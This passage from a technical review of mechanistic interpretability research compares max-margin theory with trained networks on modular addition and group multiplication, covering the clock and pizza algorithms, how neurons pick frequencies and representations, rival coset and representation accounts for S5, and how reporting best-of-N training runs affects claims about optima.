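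The number of frequencies needs another explanation. The theorem assumes squared neurons, at least 4(p − 1) of them (448 here), a very weak L2,3 penalty and training on every pair. This network has ReLU neurons, attention, embeddings and strong ordinary weight decay, and it was trained on less than a third of the pairs. It does have enough neurons, and its embeddings have room for the 112 waves (a sine and a cosine per frequency) that the full solution needs, so lack of space is not the reason.

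If a network of the theorem's kind used only these five frequencies with equal weight, the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score 2.59 against the right answer's 5, and the normalised margin would be about 48% of the maximum. Ordinary weight decay changes the comparison because its penalty is larger when the same function is spread over more neurons. If each frequency takes eight neurons, as in Morwani and colleagues' construction, five frequencies take 40 neurons and all 56 take 448. The 40-neuron network needs about 73% as much total squared weight as the 448-neuron network to reach the same margin. A single frequency would be far worse than either, so among networks built this way, the best number of frequencies under ordinary weight decay is between one and 56.

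### Why simpler networks use every frequency

The penalty can't be the only reason, because networks with one hidden layer and ordinary weight decay still spread over the frequencies, as Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network did. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table for p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) used the same weight decay setting and the same share of the pairs as Nanda and colleagues, but a single hidden layer and no embeddings.

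| Network | p | Neurons (theorem's minimum) | Training pairs | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, squared neurons | 71 | 500 (280) | all | close to evenly spread over 35 |
| He and colleagues, ReLU | 23 | 512 (88) | all | all 11 |
| Swaroop, ReLU | 97 | 256 (384) | 30% | roughly evenly spread over 48 |
| Nanda and colleagues, transformer | 113 | 512 (448) | 30% | 5 of 56 |

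Swaroop's figure pools 15 runs, so a single run may be missing some frequencies. Even so, neither training on part of the data nor having too few neurons seems to reduce a simple network to a handful of frequencies.

Chance alone could produce this coverage. If each of 512 neurons had one of 11 frequencies, drawn independently at random, a missing frequency would be practically impossible. With 56 frequencies, at least one would be missing in only about 1 run in 200. Full coverage in a wide network is therefore weak evidence that training tends toward the max-margin solution. It also follows that the frequencies of the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer were not independent.

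Those neurons all read the same embeddings. Their effective input and output weights are each a product of two matrices. As in the deep classifiers, weight decay on a product of matrices favours a few strong directions over many weak ones, and each frequency needs two directions. This would explain why the transformer keeps few frequencies, but the explanation is still a conjecture.

### The clock and the pizza

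Two networks can use the same frequencies and still compute the answer differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which just added the two embeddings. In both, the embeddings placed the numbers 0 to 58 on circles, one circle per frequency.

The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock:

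1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p.
2. Multiply their coordinates and combine the products to get the point at the sum of the two angles.
3. Give each answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The network with constant attention used a different one, the pizza:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. It lies inside the circle, either in the direction halfway between the two angles or exactly opposite.
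3. Double the angle of the midpoint, so that both cases give the direction a + b.
4. Give each answer c the score |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the sums divide the disc into slices. The extra factor in the score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, so it does not determine a slice. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but with p = 59 and k = 1, inputs 29 apart have a factor of only 0.027.

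Using several circles can compensate for the weakness of each, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. The pizza network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three. The intact network also relied mainly on these three frequencies, out of 29 available. It has embeddings but no working attention, so its small number of frequencies is consistent with the conjecture that shared embeddings limit how many a network uses.

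The clock algorithm has to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do because it multiplies each embedding by a weight that depends on the inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

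Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with different widths and intermediate strengths of attention. They report sharp transitions between the two algorithms as attention and width change. Some networks run several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some use neither algorithm. So the task alone doesn't determine the algorithm. The max-margin theorem doesn't determine it either, because it doesn't cover embeddings or attention. Its optimal network gives the right answer the same lead on every pair of inputs, as the clock does, whereas each pizza circle gives it only a small lead on some pairs.

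Even a small constraint on the weights can rule out the theorem's solution. In He and colleagues' networks, the two inputs share the same input weights, while the theorem allows separate ones. They calculated the score of every answer for a network with squared neurons, evenly spread frequencies and phases, and weights of equal size. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the scores in a common unit are 10.5 for the right answer, 7, then 4.75 each for 6 and 8, which are the doubles of the two inputs, and −1 for all the others. The network is always right, but its wrong answers don't tie as they do in a max-margin network.

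### How a neuron's frequency is decided

The theorem requires each neuron to have one frequency but doesn't specify which. He and colleagues explain how each neuron ends up with its frequency by following training from small random weights. At first, a neuron's weights are a mixture of all the frequencies, each with its own strength and phase. While the weights are small, neurons hardly affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency then grows at a speed that depends on its current strength and on how far the phases of its input and output weights are from matching.

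Small early differences determine which frequency dominates because growth speeds up as a frequency gets stronger. If the phases match and the input and output weights have equal strength m at some frequency, m grows at a rate proportional to m². If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only about elevenfold by the time the stronger one has grown a thousandfold. He et al. compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and phase mismatch. Their main proof covers neurons with squared activations early in training, while the 512-neuron network used ReLUs.

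Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, set out to derive the waves from the data, whereas He and colleagues described the weights in terms of waves from the start. In modular addition, for a fixed a, each answer is b moved a places around the circle, so the map from b to the answer is a shift. Wang and colleagues show that with small starting weights, the gradient depends mainly on these shifts. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so the shifts act on each frequency separately, and the frequencies grow independently.

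The same method makes predictions for other tasks, such as XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. For XOR, the predicted patterns are rows of a Hadamard matrix. In a network trained on XOR of the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew concentrated on these patterns.

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction for individual neurons by starting a network of 50 neurons and their simplified equations from the same weights, with p = 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the frequency that the equations predicted. There are only three possible frequencies when p = 7, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The result supports the theory, but it comes from only about 25 neurons.

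In their equations, weight decay also determines which frequencies can grow, a role it does not have in the theorem. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks a frequency of size m at a rate of λm, while the data make it grow at a rate of Cm², where C is a constant, so only frequencies that start above λ/C can grow. Wang and colleagues tested several strengths on a network with 2,000 neurons and p = 113, after giving random answers to 10% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers and failed on unseen pairs. At 0.0001 it solved the unseen pairs and also memorised the random answers, and at 0.0005 it solved the unseen pairs without memorising the random answers. At 0.001 it learned nothing. The max-margin theorem describes the limit in which the penalty goes to zero, but the network trained with no penalty did not find the Fourier solution in this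 experiment.

### Learning frequencies one at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies the order in which frequencies appear. Its theory treats training from very small weights as an alternation of two steps. In the first, neurons still close to zero turn towards whatever best matches the part of the task the network has not yet learned. Kunin and colleagues call this match the neuron's utility. In the second, the first neurons to grow large adjust together until the loss stops falling. The two steps then repeat with the remaining neurons on the part of the task still unlearned.

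In modular addition, the neuron with the highest utility is a set of cosines with a single frequency and matching phases, the same form as the max-margin neuron. The theory allows inputs other than a single 1 among zeros. Each number is encoded as a list of p values, and the next number's list is the same one shifted by one place. The highest utility at a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the list, so the network learns the strongest frequency first. In one experiment with p = 20, the network learned three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 in that order. According to the formula for the loss, learning the first removes 76% of the loss, the second 19% and the third the last 5%.

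A run stopped between two of these drops would therefore lack some frequencies, although the optimum contains them all. When each input is a single 1 among zeros, as is standard, all frequencies have the same strength, so the theory predicts no particular order and the starting weights determine it. The theory assumes neurons that square their input, squared error, very small starting weights and training on the full addition table, so it does not directly explain the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network. Kunin and colleagues also note that real loss curves don't always show such steps.

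### The shape of the wave depends on the activation function

Swaroop's ReLU networks had one frequency per neuron, but their input weights were close to square waves rather than cosines. The weights jumped between a high and a low value, with intermediate values only near the jumps. To see whether this shape helps, Swaroop built networks by hand with random phases and measured their accuracy with 128 neurons.

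| Input weights | ReLU | Squared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine waves | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| Square waves | 79.7% | 98.6% |

The theorem predicts cosines only for neurons with a squared activation. Morwani and colleagues' ReLU neurons had only around 90% of their power in one frequency, perhaps because they had learned something closer to square waves. An ideal square wave has 81% of its power in its main frequency, and one with rounded corners has more.

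The evidence that square waves are best for ReLU is thin. Swaroop compared the accuracy of a few constructions, which doesn't establish which weights minimise the loss. He et al. also used ReLUs, and cosines fitted their weights almost perfectly. Their networks differed from Swaroop's in having a smaller p, the full addition table and shared input weights, so the activation function alone does not determine the shape.

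The activation function also affects whether a network can solve the task. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLUs, then replaced them with other functions. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x| or x², but did no better than chance with x or x³. The functions |x| and x² are even, meaning that x and −x give the same output, while x and x³ are odd. ReLU(x) is the sum of an odd part, x/2, and an even part, |x|/2. When the phases are evenly spread, the contributions of the odd part cancel and the even part produces the output.

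Wang and colleagues explain this through the early gradient. If we know only a, every answer is equally likely, so the linear part of the activation function carries no information about the answer. That information comes from the squared part, which combines a with b. They found that networks with the odd function tanh generalised poorly, yet Swaroop's tanh networks got 99.6% of unseen pairs right. A likely reason is that only Swaroop's networks have biases. A bias shifts the input of tanh, so the function is no longer odd.

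When the activation function is a sine, the input weights don't need to be waves. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of inputs. For two inputs, the input weights can increase linearly with a and b. The first neuron receives 2πa/p + 2πb/p and outputs the sine of this angle. The second receives an extra π/4 from each input, so it outputs the cosine of the same angle. The output weights combine the two into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) with k = 1.

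This sine network uses one frequency and is always right, but its margin is small. Doubling the weights inside a sine doesn't simply scale the output, so the network isn't homogeneous and the max-margin theorem doesn't apply. Huang and Li also proved that ReLU networks need more neurons as the sums get longer. In their experiments, sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same size.

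### What the optimum predicts about each neuron

Networks far outside the theorem's premises also learn neurons with one frequency and matching phases, because the optimum and the early gradient depend on the same quantity, the product of strengths and phase match. Morwani and colleagues maximised this product to find the best neuron. It is also part of the utility defined by Kunin and colleagues, and it drives growth in the equations of He and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. The prediction about single neurons therefore doesn't depend on training reaching the global optimum.

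In Swaroop's experiments with random answers, the loss claim fails badly for the trained networks, but much of the structure claim holds. When 30% of the training answers were random, the networks got only 0.4% of unseen pairs right. Yet in the neurons with a clear frequency, the input and output frequencies always agreed, and the phases added up almost exactly. When Swaroop replaced all the weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, square at the input and cosine at the output, the networks got 95.8% of unseen pairs right.

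Stopping early has a similar effect. When the networks trained on clean data first got 99% of the training pairs right, they got none of the unseen pairs right, but their idealised versions got 85% of the unseen pairs right. Nanda and colleagues also found that the general solution forms before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs, which comes when weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Training longer therefore mostly cleans up neurons that already have their frequencies.

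How the neurons work together is harder to predict from the optimum. The starting weights determine which neuron gets which frequency, and the architecture influences whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The theorem correctly predicts that wide networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, but so does the assumption that each neuron's frequency is set independently. Both predict far more frequencies than the five the transformer uses.

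## Do the predictions hold for groups other than modular addition?

Modular addition is one example of a group, and Morwani and colleagues used the same proof method on many others. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them, a and b, into an element of the same set, written ab. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). A network that learns a group receives a and b and must pick out ab from all the elements.

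### The permutations of three objects

The group S3 consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways) or rotate all three (two ways). Unlike in addition, the order of the rearrangements matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but the reverse order gives CAB.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of ab. The irreducible ones are those that do not split into smaller representations, and S3 has three:

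- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the swaps.
- The standard representation places the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the plane, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes.

Each entry in these matrices gives a list of six numbers, one for each group element. There are 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 of these lists, all perpendicular to one another, so any list of six weights is a mixture of them. In modular addition, the non-trivial irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, and their entries are cosines and sines. So a neuron with a single frequency is a special case of a neuron with a single representation.

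### When the best network uses every representation

Morwani and colleagues again assume squared neurons, the L2,3 norm and training on the full table. They also assume that the group's irreducible representations consist of real numbers, which is true of the permutations of any number of objects. Under one further condition, they prove that in every max-margin network, each neuron's weights belong to a single non-trivial representation and every non-trivial representation has at least one neuron. The maximum margin is

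γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5)

where |G| is the number of elements and the sum runs over the dimensions d of the non-trivial representations. The theorem needs 2Σd³ neurons, which is 18 for S3 and 1,190 for S5, the 120 permutations of five objects.

The further condition is needed because a group's representations can differ in dimension, unlike those used in modular addition. If all wrong answers count equally, a neuron's best average margin is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the representation's dimension, so the one-dimensional sign representation has the largest. But a network that used only the sign could not distinguish the identity from a rotation, so its true margin would be zero. The proof must therefore weight the wrong answers unequally, so that the best neurons of all representations have the same weighted margin.

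For S3, the right choice is a weight of 0.275 on each of the two answers that differ from the correct one by a rotation, and 0.150 on each of the three that differ by a swap. In general, the weight for an answer that differs by the element g is proportional to

−Σ d^1.5 χ(g)

where χ(g), the character, is the sum of the diagonal entries of g's matrix. Weights can't be negative, so the sum without the minus sign has to be negative for every g except the identity. This is the theorem's side condition. It holds for permutations of up to five objects, though only narrowly for S5, where the sum is −0.3 for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle. For S6, the sum for cycles of five objects is about +11. When the condition fails, each neuron in a max-margin network still uses one representation, but the network contains only some of the representations, and only some kinds of wrong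 answer tie for second place.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with squared neurons and the L2,3 penalty on S5. Its normalised margin approached the predicted maximum. At the start of training, each neuron's weights were spread over several representations, and by the end they lay in one. Higher-dimensional representations had more neurons, as in the network constructed in the proof. Training on S3 and S4 gave similar results.

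### Networks with ordinary weight decay

The theorem was partly an attempt to explain an earlier experiment. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, and proposed that they all use one algorithm, *group composition via representations*:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of the two inputs in some representation ρ.
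2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c with the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The score for c is the character of abc⁻¹. A character is largest at the identity, so c = ab gets the highest score. In the standard representation of S3, the right answer scores 2, the three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ from it by a rotation score −1. For modular addition, this algorithm is the same as the clock algorithm.

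In one network trained on S5, the characters of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. The embeddings could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, which is what the two representations need (16 + 1). Of the 128 neurons, 7 used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one and 2 never activated. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations. When they removed the component of the activations that carries ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

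They then trained two architectures, a transformer and a network with one hidden layer, on seven groups with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects (S5 and S6), and the even permutations of five objects. In every case, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embedding and output weights, averaged over seeds. They concluded that networks learn solutions from a shared family, but that which one a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

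The evidence for arbitrariness comes mainly from 50 runs of the simple architecture on S5 that differed only in their seeds. The table compares these runs with the max-margin construction.

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Neurons in the max-margin construction | How often 50 trained networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 128 | among the two most common |
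| Standard times sign | 4 | 128 | less often |
| Two of dimension 5 | 5 | 250 each | less often |
| Dimension 6 | 6 | 432 | never |

Most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of dimension. As in modular addition, transformers learned fewer representations than the simple networks, despite having more parameters.

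Only the first half of the theorem's conclusion holds well outside its assumptions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 128 neurons are about a tenth of what it requires and ordinary weight decay favours solutions that need few neurons. But even the looser prediction that networks tend to learn the better-performing representation can fail. Chughtai and colleagues report that, for a fixed total size of the weights, the standard-times-sign representation performs better than the standard one, yet networks learned the standard one more often.

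### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, and reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. They noticed that the input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value formed a coset. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the permutations that leave object 5 in place. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. The cosets of this subgroup sort the permutations by where they send object 5.

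Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two permutations, applied one after the other, send object 5 to place 1. The first sends object 5 to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so together they send object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. In Stander and colleagues' example, the first permutation contributes 2k − 6 to the neuron's input and the second contributes 6 − 2j. The total is 2(k − j), which is zero only when j = k. The ReLU also outputs zero when k is less than j, but a second neuron with the opposite signs is active in those cases. When either neuron is active, it rules out every answer that sends object 5 to place 1. S5 has 25 pairs of object and place, and knowing which pairs are ruled out is enough to identify any permutation.

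More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of at least a million. Removing the other neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that should matter only if the account is right. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron cover both cases, lowered the loss. They pointed out that the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues does not predict this drop in loss.

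### Why matching features do not settle the algorithm

A network that never multiplies matrices could also produce the strong-looking evidence described earlier. Suppose a network counts how many of the five objects ab and c send to the same place. This count is always one more than the character of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation, so the network's scores match step 3 of the algorithm exactly, up to a constant. Its weights match too, because any list of weights that depends only on where a permutation sends object 5 is a mixture of the trivial and standard representations. The activations of such neurons also depend on ab, so a researcher can find ρ(ab) in them without learning how the network computed it.

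Stander and colleagues took this to mean that the networks multiply matrices only in the one-dimensional sign representation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes their result as refuting the earlier claim of universality. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but do not explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. The coset account allows many choices of weights, some of which would give a poor network, and does not explain why neurons leave out the trivial representation.

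Their own account starts from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For S3 these are the three corners of the triangle, and for the standard representation of S5 they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every ordered pair of vectors s and t from the set. Its contribution to the score of answer c is

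−(s · ρ(c)t) × ReLU(s · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)t)

where v is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. Each input weight depends only on where a permutation sends one of the vectors, so it is constant on cosets, and it also lies in one representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a list of weights has both properties only if it has this form.

The circuit's scores resemble characters but are not equal to them. We can compute the scores for S3, with v parallel to a side of the triangle and scaled so that the right answer scores 2.

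| How the answer differs from ab | Character | Circuit of nine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 2 |
| By a swap (three answers) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| By a rotation (two answers) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89, so a test based on correlation would support the matrix algorithm even for a network built to do something else.

The number of vectors also explains the puzzle about the standard representation. Its smallest set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the standard-times-sign representation has 10, so a complete circuit needs 100. Wu and colleagues found that how often each representation appeared in the 50 runs follows the order of these set sizes, an order that the dimensions alone do not predict.

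### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead that it gives the right answer on each input.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs where the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

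They say the idealised network gives the right answer the same margin over the other answers on every input, so one input is enough for step 2. Checking everything by brute force took 2.20 seconds per network, and their method took 0.75 seconds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all of which answer practically every input correctly. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for about half. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero doesn't refute one, because the translation into a proof may just have been too pessimistic, as they acknowledge for the coset account. Interventions like those of Stander and colleagues are weaker evidence, since Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the coset account cannot describe.

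In some of the networks where the predictions failed, v differed from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the rest, which suggests that training had stopped at a local minimum. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. All 100 networks had neurons with a single representation and constant values on cosets, so the circuits differed even among networks with the same features and nearly perfect accuracy.

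Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and look for the right structure in the wrong group. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a messy mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing them with waves that suit addition. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so we can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When analyzed with waves over the exponents, the transformer's embeddings were sparse and its neurons fell into groups that each had a single frequency.

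### What decides which representations appear

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, showed that neurons can each learn a single representation without the special penalty. They analysed squared neurons trained on the full table of any finite group, with the cross-entropy loss and weights held at a fixed length. While the network's outputs are small, the loss can be approximated in a way that makes the neurons independent of one another. Under this approximation, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if it has one. Its weights also take the form s · ρ(a)v, as in the ReLU networks that Wu and colleagues examined, though s need not come from a small set. The proof doesn't establish that the trained network is correct on every input when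 the order of combination matters, but the network was correct on every input in an experiment on one such group, which has 21 elements.

In this theory, a neuron can reach a lower loss with a low-dimensional representation, but in experiments on S4, more neurons used higher-dimensional ones. He et al. explain this by the starting weights, as in modular addition. A representation of dimension d accounts for d² of the perpendicular lists, so random weights start with more of their size in the higher-dimensional representations, and training amplifies the difference.

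This cannot be the whole explanation for Chughtai and colleagues' networks, which never learned the six-dimensional representation of S5 although it accounts for 36 of the 120 lists. Their neurons share embeddings and compete under weight decay, which may favour representations with small circuits. The encoding of the inputs can matter too, because it influences the order in which networks learn frequencies, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this result to the representations of other groups. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still have to train a network to find out which representations it learns, and that a theorem about which ones it learns would have to account for variation between seeds.

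## How often does training find the best solution, and how is that reported?

Published results about trained networks depend on which runs the researchers report, and the superposition papers chose them in different ways. Elhage and colleagues averaged runs for their phase diagrams, but for some figures they picked one network out of 1,000. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on limited data, and in some experiments they kept only the seed with the lowest training loss. Guo and colleagues trained a single network for most settings.

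| Experiment | Runs per setting | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, phase diagrams | 10 | average, without the run with the highest loss |
| Elhage and colleagues, five features in two dimensions | several | lowest loss, with the other runs plotted as loss curves |
| Elhage and colleagues, ReLU on the hidden layer | 1,000 | lowest loss |
| Henighan and colleagues, some experiments | several | lowest training loss |
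| Henighan and colleagues, loss on new data | 4 | average |
| Guo and colleagues, most settings | 1 | that run |
| Guo and colleagues, checks on a few settings | 10 | spread between seeds |

The lowest loss among many runs estimates the optimum, while a single run or an average estimates what training usually produces. A reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how reliably training finds the predicted solution.

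### What the best of N runs shows

Suppose that each run reaches the optimum with probability q, independently of the others. All N runs miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one run reaches it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Share of runs that reach the optimum | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
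| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The best of 1,000 training runs looks the same whether 1% or 99% of them reached that solution, so reporting only the best run can hide how often training fails. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with twenty neurons, only 6% of runs avoided a bad local minimum. At that rate, the best of 1,000 runs would almost certainly be a perfect copy of the target network, and the best of ten would be one about 46% of the time. We know that training usually fails at this size only because Safran and Shamir reported the share of runs that got stuck.

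For checking a derivation, however, the best run is the right one to look at, because the true minimum can't be higher than the lowest loss any run has reached. If even one network has a loss below the predicted minimum, the prediction is wrong, as happened with Guo and colleagues' approximate formula. A loss above the predicted minimum doesn't settle whether the derivation is right, because training may have failed. This check requires an accurate measurement of the loss. If researchers estimate the loss from random inputs, the lowest of 1,000 estimates will be low partly by luck, so they should measure the chosen network again on fresh inputs.

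### A thousand runs for five neurons

Elhage and colleagues did the most training runs on a variant of the toy model that adds a second ReLU, on the hidden layer. This makes individual neurons meaningful, because rotating the hidden layer now changes what the network computes. The networks had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was three quarters as important as the one before. These small networks were hard to optimise, so for each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 and showed the one with the lowest loss.

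The selected networks have very regular weights. When features are active at least half the time, each neuron stores one feature. When features are active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features still have a neuron each, while the next three share the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. When features are active at most 4% of the time, each of the ten features corresponds to a different pair of the five neurons, which uses every possible pair.

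Nobody had derived the optimum for this model, so Elhage and colleagues used the best of 1,000 runs instead. They found the same weight pattern over whole ranges of sparsity, which is mild evidence that the runs did find the optimum. If only one run in 1,000 reached the best pattern on average, the search would miss it at more than a third of the settings, and the pattern shown would change erratically from one setting to the next. This evidence can't rule out a better pattern that training never reaches.

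Elhage and colleagues add that typical solutions were "often similar" to the ones they showed, and that choosing the best run reveals more structure. They don't report what fraction of runs had this structure, so we can't tell how often a single network with five neurons would have it.

### Averaging after dropping the worst run

The rule for the phase diagrams, which drops the worst of ten runs, works well if failures are rare. If each run has a 5% chance of ending in a worse solution, at most one of the ten fails in 91% of cases, so the rule removes any failure. The chance of at most one failure falls to 74% if the failure rate is 10%, and to 15% if it is 30%.

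If some failed runs remain, the average may not match any trained network. For example, if six of the nine remaining networks store the extra feature at length 1 and three ignore it, its average length is 0.67, though no network stores it at that length. Averaging could therefore blur the trained diagram near a border, where two solutions have similar losses. McGrath's explanation, that some of the transitions are themselves smooth, would produce the same blur. Checking individual runs could distinguish the two explanations, because each run would have intermediate weights if McGrath is right.

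### Small networks need more selection

Like Elhage and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues had the most trouble with very small networks. Their results depended much less on the seed when there were more than three hidden dimensions. The need for selection therefore comes partly from studying very small networks. But researchers can draw the geometry of these networks and sometimes calculate their optimum, so training tends to be least reliable where the predictions are clearest.

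Henighan and colleagues' experiments also have two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the training set. The training set is a source because they trained on a fixed number of examples, each with 10,000 possible features. With two hidden dimensions and few examples, the networks memorised the data by placing the training examples at the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, they stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, as the number of examples increased, the loss on new data rose and then fell.

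Some random training sets are easier to memorise than others, so Henighan and colleagues trained on four different sets of each size and averaged the loss on new data. Averaging over training sets shows how the optimum varies with the data, and it can be combined with choosing the best starting weights, which brings each network closer to the optimum for its data. However, the starting weights that give the lowest training loss may not give the lowest loss on new data.

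Results can agree across random seeds and still differ from another researcher's, as a replication published with the paper shows. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same three regimes, but in his networks the pentagon appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In the middle regime, his loss on new data rose as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. He repeated his runs and got the same differences each time, so chance in the starting weights was not the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspect some difference in the training settings, but neither they nor Jermyn could identify it.

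### When all the seeds agree

Guo and colleagues repeated several settings of their much larger networks with ten seeds. The loss and the share of features represented varied so little that the spread was invisible in their plots, so they used one seed for most settings and left out most error bars. They expected the most variation near their model's continuous phase transition between partial and full representation, because fluctuations grow near such transitions in physics. But the spread in the share of features represented increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative spread in the loss had no peak near it.

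Both quantities are totals over thousands of features, so differences between individual features largely cancel. Two runs with the same totals can still produce different networks. Chance must determine which of the identical features a narrow network represents, so runs with different seeds represent the same number of features but not the same ones.

Ten matching runs also don't rule out other outcomes. Ten runs would miss an outcome that occurs in 26% of runs about 5% of the time, and one that occurs in 1% of runs about 90% of the time. All of these runs started the same way, with random directions of length 1 and biases of zero, so they could all fall short of the optimum for the same reason.

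Guo and colleagues describe a small case in which training misses the best solution. The best bias for a feature without a direction is the feature's average value, which is 0.005 in their main setup, but in trained networks these biases typically end up below zero. The ReLU then always outputs zero, so the bias gets no gradient and training cannot correct it. The extra loss is only about 0.4% of the loss from dropping the feature, and they rightly treat it as negligible. But choosing the best of many seeds would not remove it if the biases end up below zero in every run.

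### Equal losses, different neurons

Picking the network with the lowest loss also gives little guidance when very different networks have almost the same loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a network that has to recover 512 sparse features, eight of them active on average, after a fixed random matrix compresses them into 64 numbers. The network has one hidden layer, with 1,024 ReLU neurons in this experiment.

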